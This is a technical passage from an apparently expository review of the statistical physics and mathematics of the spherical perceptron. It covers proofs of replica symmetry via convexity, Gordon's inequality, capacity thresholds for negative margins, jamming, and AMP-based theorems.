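Give the weight vectors a probability density proportional to e^(−G(w)), and suppose that the second derivative of G is at least C in every direction. Then G at the midpoint of w and w′ lies below the average of G(w) and G(w′) by at least C|w − w′|²/8. Now take two sets A and B of weight vectors such that every member of A is at least a distance d from every member of B. The Prékopa–Leindler inequality, a version for densities of the Brunn–Minkowski theorem described below, gives

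P(midpoints) ≥ e^(Cd²/8) √(P(A) P(B)).

No probability exceeds 1, and so

P(A) P(B) ≤ e^(−Cd²/4).

With C = 1, N = 1,000 and d² = 0.1N, the right-hand side is about 10⁻¹¹, so if A holds half of the probability, B holds practically none. Curvature therefore rules out one-step replica symmetry breaking in its usual form, which requires several clusters that each hold a fixed share of the solutions and lie at distances of order √N from one another.

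Any proof of replica symmetry for the perceptron needs curvature as well as convexity. The bound is trivial when C = 0 because a convex set can still have large parts that are far apart. In a needle of length √N, for example, the two end thirds are far apart and each holds a third of the volume. For the perceptron, the fixed length of the weight vector provides the curvature.

### The proof by Shcherbina and Tirozzi

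Shcherbina and Tirozzi replace the sphere with a Gaussian weight e^(−z|w|²/2) on the whole space and choose z so that the typical squared length is N. They show that this changes the free entropy by only order (log N)/N. The function z|w|²/2 has second derivative z in every direction.

Their first theorem concerns any measure with density proportional to e^(−G(w)) on a convex region Γ whose boundary consists of finitely many smooth pieces. G is convex, with third derivatives that stay bounded on bounded sets. Four further conditions have constants that do not depend on N:

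- Curvature: the second derivative of G in every direction is at least C₀ > 0 wherever |w| ≤ R₁√N.
- Growth: G(w) ≥ C₁|w|² once |w|² exceeds R₂N, so that the measure cannot escape to infinity.
- Gradient: wherever G(w) ≤ NU, the length of the gradient of G is at most C₂(U)√N.
- Volume: (1/N) log ∫ e^(−G(w)) dw over Γ is at least −C₃, so that Γ is not too small.

The argument depends mainly on convexity and curvature. Most energy functions of interest satisfy the growth and gradient bounds. The volume bound matters because Γ may be the intersection of αN random half-spaces, whose volume is what we are trying to find.

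Write ⟨…⟩ for the average over the measure with the data held fixed. The theorem states that, for every unit vector e and every power p,

⟨(w·e − ⟨w·e⟩)^p⟩ ≤ C(p),

where C(p) does not depend on N. Since w has length √N, one might have expected fluctuations as large as √N in some directions. They are of order 1 in all of them, including directions that depend on the data.

The proof cuts the region with parallel hyperplanes. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, the (N − 1)-th root of the volume of a slice through an N-dimensional convex body is a concave function of the slice's position. For a cone, this root is proportional to the distance from the tip. For a ball of radius 1, it is proportional to √(1 − t²), where t is the slice's distance from the center. Concavity can fail when the body is not convex, as it does at the waist of a dumbbell.

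Shcherbina and Tirozzi take the part of Γ where G ≤ NU and cut it with the hyperplane w·e = c√N. Let s(U, c) be the logarithm of the slice's volume, divided by N. The average of any function of w·e then becomes an integral over U and c with weight e^(N[s(U, c) − U]). By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, s is jointly concave in U and c, so s − U cannot have two separate peaks. The curvature of G also rules out a flat top along which c could vary freely, because it bends the boundaries of the slices enough to make s − U fall off quadratically around its peak. Since the weight's exponent is N times s − U, c fluctuates by about 1/√N, and w·e = c√N fluctuates by an amount of order 1.

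To see what this does to the overlap, let D be the covariance matrix of the weights, with entries D_ij = ⟨w_i w_j⟩ − ⟨w_i⟩⟨w_j⟩. The theorem with p = 2 bounds every eigenvalue of D by a constant C. The squares of the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at most NC², and so

(1/N²) Σ_ij D_ij² ≤ C²/N.

There are N² entries, so the typical correlation between two weights is at most of order 1/√N. The average of a product of two weights is then nearly the product of their averages, and physicists say that the correlations factorise. In *On the Volume of the Intersection of a Sphere*, a short announcement of the proof, Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2001) note that the same bound follows from an inequality of Herm Brascamp and Elliott Lieb.

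Now write m = ⟨w⟩ and draw two replicas. A short calculation gives the variance of their overlap as

(1/N²) [ 2 m·Dm + Σ_ij D_ij² ] ≤ (2C + C²)/N,

since |m|² is at most N. For a given data set, then, the overlap stays within order 1/√N of its mean q.

### The cavity equations and the hard constraints

Mézard had used the cavity method to derive the replica-symmetric formula, assuming that different weights are almost uncorrelated. Leonid Pastur, Shcherbina and Tirozzi had later made the method rigorous, but they still needed an equivalent assumption. The proof of factorisation made this assumption unnecessary.

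Shcherbina and Tirozzi could not derive equations for q while the randomness was in the region of integration, so they moved it into G. They replaced each hard constraint v ≥ κ, where v = w·ξ/√N, with the factor H((κ − v)/√ε), which is the probability that v exceeds κ after adding Gaussian noise with variance ε. Because log H is concave, they could add −log H to G as a convex term.

For a new pattern ξ with entries ±1, v has mean m·ξ/√N and variance ξ·Dξ/N under the current measure. Averaged over ξ, this variance is ρ − q, where ρ is the mean squared length of w divided by N. The variance of ξ·Dξ/N across patterns is at most 2 Σ_ij D_ij²/N², which vanishes by factorisation, so v has nearly the same variance for almost every new pattern. The central limit theorem then makes v Gaussian because, under the smoothed measure, weights larger than log N have negligible probability.

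Adding a pattern thus multiplies the volume by H((u√q + κ)/√(ρ − q + ε)), with u a standard Gaussian number. Integrating over a single weight gives the remaining relation, and together they say that q and ρ are a stationary point of

α E log H((u√q + κ)/√(ρ − q + ε)) + q/(2(ρ − q)) + ½ log(ρ − q) − zρ/2.

Choosing z so that ρ = 1 and letting ε go to zero recovers the spherical formula. Stationary equations can have several solutions, so Shcherbina and Tirozzi also had to show that these have only one when ε is small and α < 2. That part of the proof uses a single-variable inequality that they checked numerically.

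Letting ε go to zero was the hardest step, which they had not expected. One direction is simple. A weight vector that satisfies a hard constraint with ε^(1/4) to spare receives a smoothed factor of at least H(−ε^(−1/4)), which is extremely close to 1. The smoothed volume therefore cannot be much smaller than the hard one, so the formula is an upper bound on the free entropy. The other direction is harder because the smoothed measure gives some weight to vectors that violate constraints. A hard constraint could remove nearly all the remaining volume and make log V drop sharply, while its smoothed version removed far less.

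They deal with this by hardening the constraints one at a time. Each step requires that, for the next pattern, an appreciable share of the current measure has v above κ, and only a share of order ε^(1/4) has v within about ε^(1/4) of κ, where the hard and smoothed constraints disagree most. Both conditions follow from the concavity of s(U, c) as long as the measure has not collapsed to a point. Each replacement then changes log V by at most Kε^λ on average, where K and λ are positive constants. All αN replacements change the free entropy by at most αKε^λ, which goes to zero as ε does.

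Two patterns with entries ±1 can be opposites, and then V is zero for any positive margin. To keep the logarithm finite, Shcherbina and Tirozzi replace V by e^(−LN) whenever V is smaller, then take N to infinity, followed by L. Above the threshold, the average of this truncated logarithm, divided by N, tends to −∞ in these limits.

A proof for every load was unusual for a model with random constraints. At the time, proofs for non-convex models covered only easy regimes. Talagrand (2000), in *Intersecting random half-spaces*, confirmed the formulas for Gardner and Derrida's softened version of the binary perceptron, but only at sufficiently high temperature, where violating a constraint carries only a small penalty. The softening does not make the model convex, because the fixed penalty jumps at v = κ and so, unlike −log H, is not a convex function of v. The binary weights do not form a convex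 set either.

### Gordon's inequality and a shorter route to the threshold

Stojnic obtained the threshold without computing the solution volume at all. Write w = √N x with x a unit vector, so that constraint μ reads ξ_μ·x ≥ κ. Give each constraint a multiplier λ_μ ≥ 0, with squares that add up to 1, and define

M = min over x of max over λ of Σ_μ λ_μ (κ − ξ_μ·x).

If x violates some constraints, the best λ is proportional to the shortfalls, and the inner maximum equals the length of the shortfall vector. If x violates none, every term in the sum is zero or negative. So M is positive exactly when the problem has no solution.

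M depends on αN² random numbers, the entries of all the patterns. An inequality due to Yehoram Gordon allows one to replace them with only αN + N. Take two families of mean-zero Gaussian variables, X_ij and Y_ij, such that

- E X_ij² = E Y_ij²,
- E X_ij X_ik ≥ E Y_ij Y_ik,
- E X_ij X_lk ≤ E Y_ij Y_lk whenever i ≠ l.

Then the mean of min_i max_j X_ij is at most the mean of min_i max_j Y_ij, and a similar statement holds for probabilities. Intuitively, weaker correlation within a row raises the row's maximum, and stronger correlation between rows keeps the smallest of these maxima from falling far below the others.

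Here x plays the part of the row i and λ that of the column j. Set

Y = −Σ_μ λ_μ ξ_μ·x + g₀ and X = λ·g + x·h,

where g₀ is a standard Gaussian number and the vectors g and h have αN and N independent standard Gaussian entries. Both X and Y have variance 2. For two choices (x, λ) and (x′, λ′), the covariance of Y minus the covariance of X is

(λ·λ′)(x·x′) + 1 − λ·λ′ − x·x′ = (1 − λ·λ′)(1 − x·x′).

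This equals zero when x = x′, and it is never negative because the inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1. Li verifies case by case in *Uncorrelated Gardner’s Problem* that all three conditions hold.

The problem for X is easy to solve. With the term κ Σ_μ λ_μ included, the best λ points along the positive part of g + κ and the best x points opposite to h, which gives

|(g + κ)₊| − |h| ≈ √N ( √(α E[(u + κ)₊²]) − 1 ).

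By Gordon's inequality, this is a lower bound on M, up to the single number g₀, which is negligible next to √N. So M is positive, and the problem has no solution, when α exceeds the replica-symmetric threshold α_c = 1/E[(u + κ)₊²].

The bound also implies that, above the threshold, the total squared shortfall must be at least about N(√(α/α_c) − 1)². For 1,000 weights, 2,500 patterns and κ = 0, this lower bound is about 14, compared with a shortfall of about 1,250 for a weight vector chosen without looking at the data.

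Nothing so far has used convexity or the sign of κ. This is why the formula remains an upper bound on the threshold for negative margins, as Talagrand had conjectured. Convexity enters only in the proof that solutions exist below α_c. For κ > 0, Stojnic replaces the conditions |x| = 1 and |λ| = 1 by |x| ≤ 1 and |λ| ≤ 1. Both variables now range over convex sets, and the sum is linear in each of them, so a minimax theorem permits one to exchange the minimum and the maximum:

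−M = min over λ of max over x of Σ_μ λ_μ (ξ_μ·x − κ).

Now λ is the outer variable, and a second application of Gordon's inequality bounds −M from below. The bound is non-negative if |h| ≥ |(κ − g)₊|, which for large N means α E[(κ − u)₊²] < 1. Since u and −u have the same distribution, this condition is equivalent to α < α_c, so the two bounds coincide. At κ = 0 the ball problem has the trivial solution x = 0, but we can apply the result to a small positive margin and let that margin shrink to zero. The probability of an exception decays exponentially in N on both sides of the threshold.

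The price of this brevity is that the argument yields neither the solution volume nor the overlap. Stojnic notes that the earlier proofs establish more, since they determine the free entropy. On the other hand, the method adapts easily. Gardner also considered biased patterns, in which every entry, and hence every label in an associative memory, is +1 with probability (1 + b)/2. Stojnic's version of her result is

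1/α_c = min over a of { (1 + b)/2 · E[(u + κ′ − a)₊²] + (1 − b)/2 · E[(u + κ′ + a)₊²] },

with κ′ = κ/√(1 − b²). The free number a reflects the sum of the weights, which the network can adjust to favour the commoner label. For κ = 0 and b = 0.5, where three labels in four are +1, the minimum is at a ≈ 0.44 and the capacity rises from 2 to about 2.41 patterns per weight. Each label carries less information, however, and the total stored falls slightly, from 2 bits per weight to about 1.95.

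The same technique shows the effect of changing the set of allowed weights. *Discrete perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2013) compares weights that may take any value between −1 and 1, which form a solid cube, with weights restricted to −1 and +1, which are the cube's corners. It proves that the replica-symmetric threshold is exact for the cube, but for the corners it proves only that the threshold is an upper bound. At κ = 0 the cube has the same capacity as the sphere, because one can shrink any solution until it fits inside the cube. For κ > 0 shrinking a solution reduces its margin, so the restriction to the cube affects the capacity.

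### A theorem for log-concave measures

Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020), in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures*, proved a result that does not depend on the form of the constraints. The density is again proportional to e^(−G(w)), where G depends on the random data, and Z is the integral of e^(−G(w)). The conditions are:

- The weights all lie in a fixed interval, say [−1, 1], and permuting them does not change the distribution of G.
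- For almost every data set, G is convex and twice differentiable, so the density is log-concave.
- G includes a quadratic term ε|w|²/2, where ε → 0 but Nε → ∞ as N grows. One can leave it out if G already has that much curvature.
- The standard deviation of log Z from one data set to another is much smaller than some s_N, which grows with N but more slowly than N. This must remain true after one adds to G any continuous non-random function of size at most s_N.

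The perceptron with weights in the cube and smoothed constraints is an example. Its G is a sum of convex terms −log H, and the pattern entries are independent and identically distributed, so the weights are statistically equivalent. The last condition follows from an estimate that Shcherbina and Tirozzi use. Adding one pattern changes log Z by an amount whose mean square does not grow with N, so the variance of log Z is at most proportional to the number of patterns. The standard deviation is then at most of order √N, and s_N = N^(3/4) satisfies the condition.

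The heart of the proof is the Brascamp–Lieb inequality. If the second derivative of G is at least ε in every direction, then for any smooth function f

Var f(w) ≤ (1/ε) E |∇f(w)|².

Apply this to the overlap of two replicas, f = (1/N) Σ_i w_i(1) w_i(2), a function of 2N variables. The pair has a density proportional to e^(−G(w(1)) − G(w(2))), and its exponent has the same curvature. The derivative of f with respect to w_i(1) is w_i(2)/N, and the reverse holds for w_i(2). Therefore

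|∇f|² = (|w(1)|² + |w(2)|²)/N² ≤ 2N/N² = 2/N,

and the variance of the overlap is at most 2/(Nε). With a million weights and ε = 0.01, the standard deviation is at most 0.014, and the quadratic term changes the free entropy by at most ε/2 = 0.005.

The theorem would be false without the quadratic term. A counterexample is the density on the cube proportional to exp(−N Σ_i (w_i − w̄)²), where w̄ is the mean of the weights. This density is log-concave and symmetric in the weights. It penalises differences between the weights but not their common value, so in a typical draw they all nearly equal a single number t, which is nearly uniform between −1 and 1. The overlap of two replicas is close to t₁t₂, whose variance is 1/9 however large N becomes. Like the needle, this measure is log-concave but not replica symmetric. Adding ε|w|²/2 to G confines t to a range of about 1/√(Nε) around zero and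 leaves a single overlap. The added term barely changes the free entropy, but it completely changes the overlaps in this example, so one cannot assume that the regularised and original measures have the same overlaps.

The Brascamp–Lieb bound applies to one data set at a time, so the mean overlap could still differ between data sets. To exclude this, Barbier and colleagues add another weak perturbation, a random number of terms that each involve one randomly chosen weight. Using the condition on log Z, they derive identities from the response to these terms. These identities force the mean overlap to be the same for nearly all data sets. They then show that removing the perturbation shifts the mean overlap by at most a multiple of (s_N/N)^(1/6). If log Z fluctuates by √N, this bound shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/12). For a million weights, N^(−1/12) is still about 0.3, so this part of the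 theorem is informative only about the limit of large N.

The theorem also covers averages involving three or more replicas, such as (1/N) Σ_i w_i(1) w_i(2) w_i(3), which Barbier and colleagues call multioverlaps. They expect proofs for sparse models, such as those where each constraint involves only a few weights, to need multioverlaps. In the perceptron, where every pattern involves all the weights, the ordinary overlap is enough.

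### From concentrated overlaps to a formula

Barbier and colleagues prove that the overlap stays close to its mean, but they do not determine the mean, which may depend on N. They state that the limiting distribution of the weights could differ between sequences of system sizes. To obtain a formula for the free entropy, one must also derive equations for q, using the cavity method or an interpolation between models, and prove that these equations have only one relevant solution. Barbier and colleagues hope that their result will help to establish such formulas but do not claim to have done so. For the smoothed perceptron on the cube, for example, their theorem gives replica symmetry of the regularised measure but not the free entropy.

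Its conditions exclude hard constraints and spheres. A hard constraint makes G jump to infinity, so G is not twice differentiable, and individual weights on a sphere of radius √N have no fixed bound. Shcherbina and Tirozzi used the Gaussian weight to handle the sphere and their step-by-step replacement to handle the hard constraints, and another model may need its own version of both. That convexity implies replica symmetry is therefore a theorem for the spherical perceptron with κ ≥ 0. For a new convex model, it is a well-founded expectation until someone has checked the curvature and carried out the remaining steps.

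Talagrand later treated the Shcherbina–Tirozzi model in his monograph on spin glasses and reconfirmed the predictions for the spherical perceptron. His argument is somewhat different but also uses log-concavity to control the overlap. Barbier and colleagues point out that, unlike their own theorem, it covers only the overlap of two replicas and requires the distribution of the data to be log-concave too. Gaussian patterns meet this requirement, but patterns with ±1 entries do not. When the requirement is met, one can apply variance inequalities to the patterns as well as to the weights.

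Convexity is one of several known reasons for overlaps to concentrate. Barbier and colleagues list others: high temperature, a low density of constraints, ferromagnetic interactions, and Bayes-optimal inference, in which the statistician knows the exact process that generated the data.

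## Real-valued weights with a negative margin

When κ is negative, a pattern may lie on the wrong side of the boundary by a limited distance. The replica-symmetric calculation still gives a threshold, since no step depends on the sign of κ, but that threshold is too high for every κ < 0. The solutions no longer form a convex set, and the assumption of a single overlap fails before the load reaches capacity.

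### Nearest point and farthest point

The weight vectors that satisfy the P inequalities, whatever their length, form a polytope, a convex region with flat faces. For κ > 0 the origin lies outside it, and stretching a solution gives another solution, so the sphere of radius √N contains a solution exactly when the polytope's nearest point to the origin is at most √N away. For κ < 0 the origin satisfies every constraint, and shrinking a solution gives another solution, so the sphere contains a solution exactly when the polytope's farthest point from the origin is at least √N away.

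Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, use this reformulation to show that changing the margin from positive to negative turns a convex problem, finding the shortest vector in a polytope, into a non-convex one, finding the longest. The distance from the origin can have a local maximum at any of a huge number of corners, so a search that keeps moving outwards may stop at one that isn't the farthest.

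With 1,000 weights and κ = −1, each pattern removes a cap that extends about 88° from its centre but covers only 16% of the sphere. As the caps accumulate, the remaining region breaks into pieces. *A Jammed Parisi Ansatz* (Winer and Herderschee, 2025) describes how these pieces vanish one by one until none are left.

### The stability condition

One way to test a replica-symmetric solution is to disturb it slightly and see whether the disturbance grows. For a fixed data set, let m_i be the average of the weight w_i over the solutions. Pick a pattern ξ, and let ω be the average of v = w·ξ/√N over the solutions of all the other constraints. In Mézard's cavity picture, v is Gaussian with mean ω and variance 1 − q, so a fraction H((κ − ω)/√(1 − q)) of those solutions also satisfies the constraint for ξ. Imposing it pushes the averages m_i in the direction that raises v, with strength

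g(ω) = d/dω log H((κ − ω)/√(1 − q)).

Each pattern contributes a push of ξ_i g(ω)/√N to weight i, and m_i is 1 − q times the sum of these pushes. (The full equations also subtract each weight's influence on itself.)

Now change every m_i by a small random amount with mean square ε, and follow the change around the loop:

- ω is a sum over all weights, and it changes by an amount with mean square ε.
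- The push g(ω) changes g′(ω) times as much, which gives a mean square of ε E[g′(ω)²].
- Each weight receives pushes from αN patterns, so m_i changes by an amount with mean square ε α(1 − q)² E[g′(ω)²].

The disturbance dies out if it comes back smaller than it started. This is the stability condition:

α (1 − q)² E[g′(ω)²] < 1.

If the condition fails, small differences grow until the same data set has several different sets of averages, which means there are several clusters of solutions and therefore more than one overlap. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* derives the same inequality from Parisi's equations by finding the load at which the function q(x) can stop being constant.

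With x = (u√q + κ)/√(1 − q), as in the calculation for non-negative margins, the left-hand side becomes α E[((log H)″(x))²]. At the RS threshold q tends to 1, and log H(x) is again about −x²/2 for u > −κ and practically zero otherwise. Its second derivative is therefore −1 with probability Φ(κ) and 0 in all other cases, and the condition reduces to

α_c Φ(κ) < 1.

Φ(κ) is the fraction of constraints that are tight at the threshold, so α_cΦ(κ) is the number of tight constraints per weight. This number is about 0.44 at κ = 1, exactly 1 at κ = 0, 1.47 at κ = −0.5, 2.11 at κ = −1 and 3.94 at κ = −2.

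These values cross 1 at κ = 0 for a simple reason. One can rearrange Gardner's formula as

1/α_c = Φ(κ) + κ [κΦ(κ) + φ(κ)],

where the bracket is the average of (u + κ)₊ and is therefore always positive. So 1/α_c is larger than Φ(κ) when κ is positive and smaller when κ is negative. The RS solution is stable at capacity for every positive margin, marginal at zero, and unstable for every negative margin.

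The replica-symmetric solution can still be stable at lower loads. Solving the equation for q numerically at κ = −1 shows that the stability condition first fails at α ≈ 7.9, where q ≈ 0.70. The actual capacity threshold is above α = 12.

The polytope gives an independent reason to reject the RS answer. Its farthest point is always a corner, and with random patterns exactly N constraints are tight at a corner, because N hyperplanes in general position determine a point. When κ < 0, the last solution to disappear as the load grows must therefore have N tight constraints. But for N = 1,000 weights and κ = −0.5, the RS calculation predicts about 1,470 tight constraints, which is impossible. At κ = 1, the relevant point is the nearest one. It can lie in the middle of a face, where fewer constraints are tight, so a prediction of 437 is consistent.

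### Jamming

The same count also appears in the physics of granular materials. Grains poured into a box move freely until they are crowded enough to lock together, which physicists call jamming. Franz and Parisi (2015), in *The simplest model of jamming*, proposed the perceptron as a minimal model of this. The weight vector is the position of a single particle on the sphere, and each pattern is a fixed obstacle that keeps the particle out of a cap. The particle jams at the capacity threshold, where the obstacles leave it no allowed position. One can reach the threshold by adding obstacles, which raises α, or by enlarging them, which raises κ.

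Franz and Parisi found two regimes. In the convex regime, jamming is hypostatic, meaning that the particle touches fewer obstacles than it has directions in which to move. In the non-convex regime, jamming is isostatic, with as many contacts as directions, so losing a single contact frees the particle to move. Jamming there is also critical, meaning that the contact forces and the gaps to obstacles the particle nearly touches follow power laws near zero.

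Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2017) worked out the phase boundaries in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*. The power-law exponents match those for the jamming of hard spheres in high dimensions. This is good evidence for full replica symmetry breaking (RSB) in the perceptron, since the exponents come from the full-RSB solution.

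The route to jamming depends on the margin. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* summarises the phase diagram:

- For margins slightly below zero, the single overlap spreads continuously into a range of values as α passes the stability limit, and the system enters the full-RSB phase.
- In a band of more negative margins, a phase with two overlap values (1RSB) comes first, and full RSB follows at a higher load.
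- For margins below this band, the solutions break up before the RS solution becomes unstable. They first form exponentially many clusters, but, as with binary weights, the RS formula still gives the correct solution volume. At a higher load, a few clusters hold most of the volume and the 1RSB formula takes over. Each cluster then develops a continuous hierarchy inside it, in what physicists call a Gardner phase.

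Theories of glass in infinitely many dimensions have the last sequence too.

In the perceptron, the pressure is −(1/α) times the derivative of the free entropy with respect to κ, and it measures how much volume the particle loses when the obstacles grow. Near jamming, it diverges as 1/(α_c − α), though this law had not been proved as of 2025. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* uses the law to locate thresholds by plotting the inverse pressure against α and extending the line to zero.

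### How far off the symmetric threshold is

Winer and Herderschee found a compact way to improve on the RS threshold. V⁰ is 1 when V is positive, and for small positive n the power Vⁿ is close to 1 if V > 0 and equal to 0 if V = 0. The limit of E Vⁿ as n → 0 is therefore the probability that the problem has a solution at all. A standard Parisi matrix, whose overlaps don't depend on n, always gives 1 for this limit. So Winer and Herderschee let the overlap approach 1 along with n, setting q = 1 − γn. The matrix then has one eigenvalue n(γ + 1) and n − 1 eigenvalues γn, and its log-determinant tends to log((γ + 1)/γ). The result is

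(1/N) log P(solution exists) = min over γ of { ½ log((γ + 1)/γ) + α log E exp(−(κ − u)₊²/(2γ)) }.

At κ = 0 one can do the minimisation by hand. For α ≥ 2 the minimum is

α log α − (α − 1) log(α − 1) − α log 2,

which is exactly the exponent that Cover's count of labellings gives. With 1,000 weights and 3,000 patterns, for example, a random labelling is separable with probability around e^(−170).

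For negative margins, the threshold is the load at which the minimum first drops below zero. When γ is very large, the bracket is approximately (1 − α E[(u + κ)₊²])/(2γ), which changes sign at Gardner's threshold. If κ is below about −0.6, the bracket is negative at some finite γ for some loads below Gardner's threshold, so the threshold is lower than Gardner's.

Stojnic (2023), in *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity*, obtained the same numbers by a different method, a hierarchy of comparison inequalities that extends Gordon's. The two calculations together give the following thresholds.

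| Margin κ | RS | 1RSB with q₀ = 0 | 1RSB | Excess of RS over 1RSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.770 | 4.770 | 4.700 | 1.5% |
| −1 | 13.27 | 12.78 | 12.32 | 7.7% |
| −1.5 | 43.77 | 37.36 | 36.57 | 20% |
| −2 | 173.3 | 126.2 | 125.4 | 38% |
| −3 | 4,916 | 2,526.3 | 2,526.1 | 95% |

The third column comes from the formula with q = 1 − γn. This formula gives a restricted version of the 1RSB threshold, in which solutions in different clusters have zero overlap, although Winer and Herderschee equate it with the 1RSB threshold itself. At κ = −1.5, Stojnic gets 37.36 with that overlap fixed at zero. When he lets it vary, it settles at about 0.47 and the threshold falls to 36.57. In Winer and Herderschee's table, their two levels of approximation differ by 3.6% at κ = −1. They put the discrepancy below 0.01%, but this holds only at κ = −3.

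Stojnic reports that another step of symmetry breaking lowers the threshold by only about 0.1% at the margins he tried, so the full-RSB value should lie just below the 1RSB column. One step is therefore a very good approximation for the threshold, but it fails for the exponents at jamming, which require full RSB.

### What is proved

For negative margins, Gordon's inequality gives the RS threshold as an upper bound on the capacity. Stojnic later lowered this bound by applying the inequality to an exponential of the cost instead of the cost itself. The new bound coincides with the third column of the table, so it is lower than the RS threshold only for κ below about −0.62. This proves that the RS threshold is wrong in that range. Between −0.62 and 0, the evidence against it is the instability and the 1RSB calculation.

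A perceptron with a positive margin can also lose convexity if it is allowed to misclassify some patterns. In *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors*, Stojnic (2013) proved that Gardner's RS formula for a memory with a fixed fraction of errors is an upper bound on the capacity. He also showed how to lower this bound, though his numerical results suggest that the RS value is often fairly close to the true capacity.

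Montanari and colleagues settled the limit of very negative margins. They proved that the threshold is

α_c(κ) ≈ log|κ| / Φ(κ) as κ → −∞,

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The RS formula gives κ²/(2Φ(κ)) in the same limit, which is too large by a factor of κ²/(2 log|κ|). That factor is about 22 at κ = −10 and grows without limit. A cruder guess also misses. Each pattern removes a fraction Φ(κ) of the sphere, so one might expect the solutions to run out when the number of patterns per weight reaches some constant multiple of 1/Φ(κ). This has the right order of magnitude but lacks the factor log|κ|.

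The upper half of their result uses Stojnic's improved bound. For the lower half, they had to prove that solutions exist, and they used the second-moment method. If Z is a non-negative random quantity that is positive only when a solution exists, then

P(Z > 0) ≥ (E Z)² / E Z².

The solution volume V is a poor choice for Z because the exponent for pairs of solutions rises with their overlap q from q = 0, which makes E V² exponentially larger than (E V)². The slope at q = 0 is α times the square of the average of v over the values the constraint allows. Montanari and colleagues therefore multiply each weight vector's contribution by e^(−cv) for every pattern, and choose c so that the average of v becomes zero. This makes the slope zero, and pairs with zero overlap then dominate E Z² as long as the load is not too high. This works only for κ < 0, because reweighting cannot make the average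 of v zero if all its allowed values are positive.

Montanari and colleagues also analysed a simple algorithm for finding solutions. It draws a random direction and looks for the weight vector that extends farthest in that direction, subject to the constraints and to |w| ≤ √N, which is a convex problem. If this vector has length √N, it is a solution on the sphere. They proved that this happens with high probability when α < 1/Φ(κ), and that the vector is too short when α > 1/Φ(κ).

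While w has its full length, about a fraction Φ(κ) of the constraints is tight at the optimum. The number of tight constraints therefore reaches N at α = 1/Φ(κ), which is enough to fix w at a corner inside the ball. For κ = −1 this load is about 6.3, roughly half the capacity. For very negative margins, the algorithm falls short of capacity by a factor of log|κ|.

Better algorithms may close part of the gap. One candidate is an incremental form of approximate message passing (AMP), a family of iterative algorithms whose behaviour in large random problems follows a few scalar equations exactly. The incremental form provably reaches capacity if the overlaps of typical solutions fill an interval without gaps. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* finds that this condition holds in the full-RSB phase but not in the 1RSB or Gardner phases, so the guarantee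 does not cover all negative margins. The same paper finds that gradient descent stops short of capacity whether or not the overlaps have a gap.

### A theorem that does not need convexity

Instability rules out the RS formula for negative margins. Conversely, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* that, for a broad class of problems, convex or not, the RS formula is exact when the stability condition and one further condition hold.

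They consider the smallest value of

(1/N) [ Σ_μ L(y_μ, w·ξ_μ/√N) + Σ_i R(w_i) ],

where L is a loss that measures how badly w fits each data point and R is a penalty on the weights. The patterns are Gaussian, and the labels may depend on a hidden target vector. One can also require |w|²/N to lie between two given numbers, which includes the sphere. The RS formula expresses the minimum through an explicit function of six numbers, among them the length of w and its overlap with the target. The theorem says that the true minimum converges to this value. Under a further smoothness condition, it also gives the length and overlap of the best w, and hence its distance from the target.

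Both conditions involve the proximal map. For a data point with label y, this map takes a number x to the z that minimises

½(z − x)² + T L(y, z).

In cavity terms, x is the output the model would give for this point if the point were left out of the data, and z is the output once it is included. The first term penalizes moving the output, and T, which comes from the RS solution, sets how easily the output moves. A similar map for R describes how each weight responds.

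The first condition is that both maps have bounded slopes. A non-convex loss can violate it, because z may jump from one minimum to another as x varies. z cannot jump if T L″ is always above −1 by some fixed amount, because the quadratic term then outweighs the negative curvature of the loss. The second condition is the stability condition, which requires the product of α, the mean squared response of the outputs, and the mean squared response of the weights to be less than 1.

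Stability would not be enough without the first condition. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the proximal map of the penalty is the sign function, which jumps at zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to binary weights, and a stable RS solution can be wrong for them.

For the perceptron on the sphere, no w satisfies every constraint above capacity, so we minimize the total loss with L = ½(κ − v)₊², half the squared shortfall. For x < κ the proximal map gives z = (x + Tκ)/(1 + T), and the stability factor is αΦ(κ)(T/(1 + T))². Requiring w to have length √N fixes (T/(1 + T))² = α_c/α, where α_c is the RS threshold. The load α therefore cancels, and the factor is again α_cΦ(κ). For κ > 0 the theorem applies at every load above capacity, and the smallest possible total squared shortfall is N(√(α/α_c) − 1)² to leading order. Gordon's inequality had given this expression as a lower bound.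 For κ < 0 the stability condition fails at every load above α_c.

The theorem's proof also begins with Gordon's inequality, which bounds the minimum from below without using convexity. To show that some w attains the bound, Vilucchio and colleagues run an AMP algorithm. Each round computes the outputs from the current weights, applies the proximal map of the loss, passes the result back to the weights, and applies the proximal map of R. Correction terms cancel the influence each weight would otherwise have on itself through the previous round. This keeps the quantities Gaussian, with variances that a scalar recursion predicts.

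Vilucchio and colleagues start the algorithm at a vector that has the predicted length and overlap with the target. Under the stability condition, the difference between successive rounds then shrinks geometrically, for the same reason that a small disturbance dies out in the cavity loop. The loss of the resulting w converges to Gordon's bound, so the bound is the true minimum. The algorithm is not a practical way to fit data because its starting point uses the hidden target. It proves that a good w exists, but does not show whether gradient descent would find one.

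One application is regression with outliers. With the squared loss, a data point's pull on the fit is proportional to its error, so a few outliers can dominate. The Huber loss caps the pull at a constant ξ. With Tukey's loss, a point with error e has a pull of e(1 − e²/ξ²)² up to |e| = ξ and zero beyond. For ξ = 3, an error of 10 has a pull of 10 under the squared loss, 3 under the Huber loss and zero under Tukey's.

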